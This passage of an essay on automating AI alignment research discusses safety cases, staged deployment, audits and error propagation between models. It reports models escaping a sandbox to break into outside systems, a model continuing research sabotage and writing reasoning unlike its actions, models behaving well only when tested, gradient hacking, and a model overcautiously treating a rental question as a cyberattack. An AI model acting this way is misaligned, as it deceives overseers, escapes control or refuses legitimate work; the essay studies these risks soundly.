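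The answers also have to be combined. In the original form of debate, one false step defeats a claim because the claim is a chain of deductions. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on each other. A judge could correctly conclude, in a separate debate about each of the ten papers, that the paper doubles the odds, and still arrive at 0.1% instead of 17% by treating the papers as independent.

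An opponent in a debate about the whole assessment could point out the shared assumption if it knew about it. The judge would then have to decide whether the assumption has a 20% or a 2% chance of being false, which largely determines the answer. Prover-estimator debate comes closer to what is needed because its estimator assigns a probability to every combination of subclaims, but it can handle only a few subclaims at a time.

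The main alternative is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that they do equally well on harder ones. For example, a developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, predicting their results may teach the agent little about honesty. The developer would need either a good theory of how skills carry over or a way to judge the harder task, which is the original problem.

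### What the remedies would cost

Engineers who write safety cases sometimes map dependencies with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links each claim to the claims its probability depends on. For the ten papers, the network would have twelve points, ten for the papers, one for the assumption and one for whether the model is scheming. It would need 42 probabilities, compared with 4,095 for a table of every combination.

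People would still have to supply those 42 probabilities, mostly by judgement, and they can't include an assumption nobody has noticed. The map can also go out of date quickly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to influence its own training (gradient hacking). Every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once, so a developer would have to review the network for each new model.

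Another proposal is to replace a large body of research with a few new papers that convey its content. One agent would write the papers, and a second would try to predict the original research's conclusions from them alone. The papers would score higher if the predictions were more accurate. Reviewers could then spend much longer on each paper and would have fewer connections to consider, since ten papers form 45 pairs and three papers form only three.

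But this score measures how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones. If the old papers share a false assumption, new papers that repeat their mistaken conclusions will score well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents on the score, which would reward the writer for exploiting the second agent's weaknesses. Picking the most important existing papers would take less work, but people would have to trust whoever picked them.

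Developers could also measure how well reviewers find errors. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. Suppose the reviewers find 18 of 20 planted errors, along with 45 genuine ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers have found 90% of the genuine errors, so there were about 50 and five remain. If genuine errors are half as likely to be found as planted ones, there were about 100 and 55 remain.

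That difference matters because training on approval may have left the genuine errors that reviewers find hardest to catch. The exercise also takes expert time, and someone has to keep the spoiled papers out of the real evidence. The exercise would still show which kinds of error reviewers tend to miss.

Bowkis and colleagues also want to test whether agents can forecast groups of related events, because the forecasts could be checked against what happens. A good result would show that an agent can combine related evidence on those subjects. It would be weaker evidence that the agent can do the same for scheming, where it may not know what the papers have in common.

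### Objections to the argument

Some readers thought the paper overstated the risk of overconfidence. They argued that people who know AI-made research contains hidden errors will trust it less, so a million AI-made papers might persuade them no more than a few thousand human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort, and decision-makers' beliefs would change little.

Distrust helps, but only if people apply it to the whole group of papers. Reviewers who discount each paper separately can still become overconfident if there are enough papers. Suppose they treat each paper as multiplying the odds by 1.2 instead of 2. After ten papers, they would put the risk at 14%, close to the 17% in the example. After 100 papers, they would put it at about one in 80 million, while the real risk would still be 17%.

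Better tools might help reviewers see what papers have in common. One suggestion was an interface that lists each project's assumptions and data and lets a reviewer repeat the work with one click. If three projects used the same faulty dataset, the reviewer would see that all three were unreliable. A researcher who had built prototypes of such an interface hadn't yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

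A more basic criticism was that better ways of combining evidence don't help if everyone has framed the problem wrongly. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen, so their calculations followed from the data but missed the danger. Autopilots sometimes did exactly what their specifications required while aircraft flew into the ground. Researchers from outside the engineering teams had to explain how crews became confused about what the automation was doing.

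Bowkis and colleagues partly allow for this, since their example concerns a mistaken theory and they list choosing research directions among the hard tasks. But their proposed remedies mostly help people examine existing research. The loan example suggests that a developer should also ask outsiders what the research has left out.

An engineer who tests physical AI systems thought the hard part was smaller than the paper implies. Test engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations they have tried and whether the system behaved well in them, which turns part of a vague judgement into something people can check. The engineer conceded that this wouldn't solve the problem of related evidence or show that a test was relevant to alignment. This kind of measurement also works poorly if a model behaves differently because someone is testing it.

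Others hoped that AI systems would build a complete theory of alignment instead of testing each new model. A strong enough theory would make results easier to combine, because the decision to deploy could rest on one argument rather than hundreds of separate findings. People would still have to judge whether the theory was right and whether its assumptions held for the model they wanted to deploy.

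### How OpenAI stages the decision

OpenAI has moved part of the deployment decision to before training ends. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

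Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review has to consider both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before this stage |
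|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Isolation and monitoring | – |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests or actions) and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, including replays of past coding sessions |
| Release | Many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Wider safety tests, automated attacks, outside tests for the most capable models, and a review of alerts from staff use |

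OpenAI says the risk changes greatly when its staff start using a model, because the model's actions can then directly affect the company's own development systems. A mistaken assessment could therefore lead to serious harm before the model is released to the public. But staff use also provides evidence from real work, which doesn't depend on the same assumptions as evidence from artificial tests.

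That independence is valuable because several kinds of test can fail together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and says that each has shortcomings. A model that can recognise tests and behaves well when it does may pass both the fixed tests and the audits. Counting these results as independent would then repeat the mistake in the ten-paper example. Monitoring real work is less vulnerable to this problem, although a model may also behave better if it knows someone is monitoring it.

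Safeguards can share weaknesses too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models used one internal service, intended for fetching software packages, both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate and to reach the internet. They therefore got past two barriers through a single service. After another research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

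People outside OpenAI now examine some of the evidence. The company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside review makes it less likely that all the reviewers share the same bias, but it helps less if the outsiders use the same tests and assumptions as OpenAI's staff.

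The company still makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model fell short on safety. In that case the evidence gave OpenAI a reason to stop, whereas reviewers of ten favourable papers would have to find the shared assumption themselves.

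## The order of checks when AI research feeds back into training

Once a company starts using a model, that model may help design the training of the next one. Training signals and research outputs then form a chain. A research agent trained on one signal may invent a new way of producing signals, and the model trained on those new signals does the next round of research. An error at any step can pass to the next, and it usually gets harder to remove with each step.

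### How a small error spread between models

ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Nobody found this alarming at first, but the habit grew in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward used to train Nerdy, a personality that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem.

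The error then spread:

1. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward never applied to those.
2. Model-written answers became examples for further training. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits.
3. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

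Goblins are easy to notice and search for. If the reward had favoured slightly overconfident conclusions, users might never have complained, and no word search would have found the affected examples.

### Who writes the method and what people check

*Automation collapse*, a 2024 post by researchers at UK AISI, asks what would justify letting AI agents design a training method. It describes three levels of automation:

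| Level | Who writes the method | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-written | People, with AI filling in details | That the details can't make the method unsafe |
| 2. Test-only | AI, perhaps from a rough human idea | How the trained models do on tests |
| 3. Reviewed | AI | The test results, the method and the reasoning behind it |

Debate is a human-written method because people set the rules, while AI systems supply the arguments. The post leaves out a further level, at which people trust AI systems to know when they are right, because that level would require more capable systems than most plans start with.

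In the test-only approach, people set up a controller (the agent doing the research), an environment where it can train models and collect data, and a set of tests. This looks attractive because nobody has to understand the method. But if the controller produces a model that passes every test, people still need a reason to think that an unsafe model would have failed.

If they study what the controller did and why the result should be safe, they are using the reviewed approach. Otherwise they need an argument that the controller, the environment and the tests together would catch any unsafe model. People designed that arrangement, and the AI only filled in details, though the details now include the training algorithm. The test-only approach therefore collapses, as the post's title indicates, into a human-written method that needs the same safety argument as any other.

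Suppose a developer won't train a model by debate because the human judges might share a blind spot. The developer instead lets an agent search for a better method and tests the candidates with those same judges. The risk remains, and the agent can now search for methods that score well because of the blind spot.

According to the post, the safety argument must address several known problems. Models already exceed human knowledge of some subjects, so people may be unable to judge individual steps. Steps that each look safe may add up to something unsafe. A model may detect that an argument is flawed without being able to show where, and people may give the same wrong answer to every phrasing of a question.

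Some developers would reply that they don't fully trust their tests, but that the controller searches too little to exploit them. They then need an argument about how much searching is too much. The post doesn't oppose test-only research, which might be much faster, but argues that developers should make this argument before the work begins, because automating safety research may also speed up the development of riskier models.

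### What reviewing the reasoning asks of people

In the reviewed approach, people have to judge new algorithms, new kinds of experiment and the AI's reasoning about both. *Automation collapse* recommends deciding in advance who will judge these and what evidence they will accept.

One of its examples concerns honeypots, situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Suppose one in 10,000 paraphrases of a harmless request triggers a harmful answer. A controller that tries 30,000 paraphrases has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. It can then present that paraphrase as an ordinary request that exposed a misaligned model. To interpret the result, reviewers need to know how the controller found the prompt and how likely anyone is to write it.

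A commenter asked why a prompt so close to a realistic one shouldn't count. A co-author replied that the failure is real, and that a developer who rejects every model with such weaknesses can reject this one. But the failure is poor evidence that the model intends harm.

Reviewers may also miss fairly simple faults. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to secretly give safety researchers faulty outputs or a faulty model and see whether they notice. Researchers who missed simple flaws would be unlikely to find subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks most of it doesn't work in its current form, though a similar test might.

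### Does the reviewed approach collapse too?

One commenter offered a more general version of the argument. The process that produces the new model could be a single training run, or a series of models that train, test and write safety arguments for one another, with a person who can reject the result. People can study the description of the process before running it, or run it and examine the output. If they rely on the output, they need an argument for why their observations show that the model is safe. One of the post's authors accepted this as "a clean alternative framing".

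The commenter pointed out that the same applies when process X produces an argument for people to read. Someone needs a reason beforehand to believe that people accept such arguments only when they are sound, and the arguments may be unlike any that people have judged before. Another commenter asked why the reviewed approach doesn't fail the way the test-only one does, but nobody in the discussion answered.

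In the process X version, the distinction does disappear, because "AI writes the method and people reject the bad ones" is also a procedure designed by people and needs its own safety argument. But the argument for test-only research has to cover every unsafe model that the controller might produce, whereas the argument for reviewed research has to show that particular reviewers, with a particular amount of time and help, rarely accept bad reasoning. Developers can partly measure this on questions with known answers, and reviewers can refuse anything they don't understand. The argument is fairly short if the AI's reasoning is a proof in Lean with a statement that people understand. If the reasoning is a prediction of how a superhuman model will behave, nobody yet has a good argument that reviewers would catch the mistakes.

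The human-written level isn't automatically safe either. The commenter who asked about the reviewed approach also asked how people become confident that the AI's details are harmless. That confidence presumably has to come from tests or reading too.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose research agent A proposes a technique for correcting wrong labels in training data, as agents did in the April 2026 study of weak-to-strong supervision. The company uses the technique to train model B, which will do the next round of research and help design model C. The technique has a hidden flaw that tends to reverse labels that correctly mark overconfident answers as bad.

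| Step | What to check | What an error reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The signal that trained A | Rewards for fresh answers, and A's conduct in research | Everything A writes | Retrain A before it starts work; later, also recheck its research |
| 2. The technique A proposes | Reserved tests and side effects | Every model trained with the technique | Drop it, at almost no cost |
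| 3. The rewards while B trains | Expert grades of B's current answers | B and any data it writes | Return to an earlier copy and remove the data |
| 4. The assessment before B is used | B's safety, and whether people can judge its research | B's users, company systems and later research | Retrain B, at considerable cost |
| 5. The watch kept on B | Real work, complaints and later findings | C, if its training has begun | Withdraw B and trace its results; some harm may remain |

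#### The signal that trained the agent

Errors in A's own training may come to light only after A has done a lot of research. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical fault that exposed about 8% of chains of thought, the models' written reasoning, to the reward function. The fault went unnoticed throughout the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Rewarding a model based on its chain of thought can teach it to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. The agents in the April study ran on Opus 4.6, so the fault weakens any check that relied on reading their reasoning. It doesn't make the study's results wrong, since people could test the methods directly.

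Developers can also test how an agent behaves as a researcher. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic had models continue work in which small actions had already compromised the research. Claude Mythos Preview continued compromising it in 7% of cases, down from 12% for an earlier version of the model but above the 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Because the test began with the sabotage under way, these figures don't mean that 7% of the model's research is compromised. Mythos was also much more likely to write reasoning that didn't match what it did, which suggests that reading its reasoning would be a weaker safeguard than it was for the older models.

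#### The technique

This is the best time to catch the flaw, because no model depends on the technique yet. Besides running the usual tests for a new technique, reviewers should check whether the technique spoils evidence they will need later. In an interview recorded by 80,000 Hours in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the debate proposal and former chief scientist of UK AISI, described work in which training models to be consistent accidentally made their reasoning harder to read. A lighter form of the training avoided the problem. Both versions would have scored well on a benchmark that measured only consistency.

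Reviewers could catch the label-correcting flaw by reading a sample of the labels that the technique changed. If 80 of the 100 they read had been right before the change, they could reject the technique without training anything.

#### The rewards

If the checks miss the flaw, B will be rewarded for overconfidence. Experts grading B's current answers may notice this if they grade before seeing the technique's labels. They should also sample tasks that the technique doesn't touch, since the goblins spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. The developer can restore an earlier copy of B, but this won't remove answers already added to other datasets. The developer can find those answers with a record of which model wrote each example and under which reward.

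Letting A do the grading is risky because A may be a weak judge. Irving compares a weak judge to a Go opponent of fixed strength. A program that trains against such an opponent for long enough learns tricks that beat it, but then loses badly to a stronger player. Irving, once a strong amateur, found that his own game also got worse when he played too many weak opponents.

Companies are counting on each model being good enough to guide its successor towards good behaviour. Irving thinks this could work if models start close enough to good behaviour, in which case small errors would tend to shrink. If they start too far away, or the training method is wrong, the errors would grow. He doesn't think anyone understands the process well enough to say which will happen.

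#### The assessment

For an ordinary product, the assessment must show that B is safe to use. For a model that will do research, Bowkis and colleagues also require that people can judge its work well enough to assess C. Suppose there is a 99% chance that B is safe and, if it is, a 95% chance that people can judge its research. The chance that both hold is about 94%. Over five cycles with the same figures, the chance that both hold every time is about 74%.

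If the tests also come from A, the technique and the evidence for it could share a blind spot. Old tests can't simply replace them, because tasks get easier as models become more capable, and Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks must therefore be reselected for each model.

If an audit finds a problem, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends finding the likely cause, rewinding the fine-tuning as far as necessary and trying again. The plan's weakness is that repeated attempts also select for models that pass the audits. Suppose the audits pass every well-aligned model and miss 5% of misaligned ones. A model that passes then has about a 0.6% chance of being misaligned if one attempt in ten produces a misaligned model, and about a 31% chance if nine in ten do.

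The developer doesn't know which case applies, but five failures in a row would be strong evidence for the second. A clean audit of the sixth model would then be much less reassuring than one on the first try. Anthropic thinks a developer with many excellent, varied audits might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times without undermining them, but that a handful of attempts could be too many for a developer with only two or three audits.

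#### The watch afterwards

Once B is at work, its overconfidence affects its papers, and reviewers who trust them may approve techniques that make C even more overconfident. Monitoring has to find the problem before C's training starts. With the goblins, OpenAI found the problem after a later model's training had started. A developer could therefore keep B's research out of training for a fixed period while people watch B on real work and try to repeat its results.

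If the problem appears later, the company can withdraw B in a day, but it also has to find every dataset, technique and test that B influenced. Finding them is much harder if B is misaligned and acts to avoid detection. Anthropic warns that such a model could sabotage research in ways that people "fail to notice or unwind".

### Training agents on research or on easier tasks

The developer also has to choose what to train research agents on. One option is to have judges score the agents' research and use the scores as rewards. The judges then have to recognise good research in papers that may be written to impress them, and keep doing so as the agents improve.

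The other option is to train on easier tasks with reliable marks. Bowkis and colleagues list three claims that need support before anyone relies on the skill carrying over:

- An agent that does well on the easier task also does well at research.
- This stays true when the agent moves from training to real use.
- The agent's performance itself holds up in real use.

Online training can help with the second and third claims but not the first. Models' success at writing isn't good evidence for the first claim, because people can judge writing and have probably trained models on it directly.

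Irving distrusts transfer partly because of his work on Sparrow, a model DeepMind trained in about 2022 to answer factual questions without making racist statements. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested more capable models would not make this mistake. Irving agreed that transfer may improve with capability, but said Claude Fable had recently treated his question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

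A critic of Carlsmith asked how, if a developer trains an agent on insights that people can check, anyone would find out that it keeps missing other insights. Carlsmith replied that, unless the agent is deliberately withholding them, this is like the problem of getting an AI to suggest a better model design, which companies have strong reasons to solve. The critic largely agreed, but thought that the methods that eventually work might differ so much from current ones that other expectations about AI would turn out to be wrong too.

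Developers can test whether training on easy tasks transfers to research by using projects that finished after a model's training data ends. They could train copies of the model on different easy tasks and see which copy comes closest to the known results. Older models are useful for this because more projects have finished since their training. The test only covers questions that people managed to settle, though, and transfer may be easiest on those.

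The two options also work together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that it may be more efficient to train on the easier task and use a scalable oversight method only to check whether the skill carried over. The judges might then need a few hundred careful verdicts instead of 100,000 quick ones. Since those verdicts never become rewards, the agent can't learn to exploit them, though choosing the agent the judges rate highest out of many would bring back some of that problem.

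### Starting now or automating less

Carlsmith favours first automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Large amounts of it could then help people automate conceptual research safely. For example, agents might find better ways to detect scheming or hidden errors that people could use to check the next agents' arguments. Anthropic gives similar reasons for starting with measurable kinds of misbehaviour: benchmarks for them exist, progress depends on scarce researcher time, and the work is comparatively safe to automate. But Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

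*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) distinguished automating a process that people designed from automating research itself, including the choice of ideas. It recommended starting on the first immediately but doubted that models at the time could do the second. That doubt is partly out of date, because agents have since invented useful training techniques, though their judgement about what to study remains weak.

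Timing matters because other companies' agents will also be making AI more capable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* asks whether alignment research can be automated as fast as capabilities research. Capabilities research has many more tasks where someone can safely try an idea and see what happens. A reader of Carlsmith's essay made the same point about whole companies, arguing that revenue shows whether capabilities are improving and that a company can recover from a failed attempt, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, and he wants limits on its pace even if automated alignment works.

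*Automation collapse* makes the case for automating less. If developers have a good argument that their automated scheme is safe, the same argument may support a simpler scheme, with these advantages:

- People can analyse it more easily.
- It can use weaker models, which are available sooner and less likely to be misaligned.
- It is easier to isolate and monitor.
- It may cost less.

For example, a controller might design elaborate experiments to find honeypots that expose a misaligned model. That only works if such honeypots exist, the controller can find them, and developers can get it to try. If slightly stronger versions of those assumptions held, people could instead train one model to rewrite situations until another misbehaves, without any open-ended research. When asked what "less automation" meant, one of the post's authors said it mainly meant narrowing what the controller can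 do. The author didn't claim that this is always possible, and added that the idea is hard to test while nobody has a well-developed argument that people can recognise correct automated safety work.

For the next few cycles, the two positions lead to much the same work, since research that people can check by experiment often fits a narrow set-up. They diverge when the narrow set-ups run out, because Carlsmith's plan then depends on the early research having made reviewers better at judging conceptual arguments. Developers can measure whether reviewers have improved by repeating the planted-error exercise in each cycle, with errors of similar difficulty. If agents keep improving and the share of planted errors that reviewers find doesn't rise, the cycles are producing more research without making it easier to check.

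Extra checks also take time, which competing companies may not allow. Irving expects that the training methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and suggests that a temporary pause could allow time for methods 2 to 10 times slower. He told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow down now.
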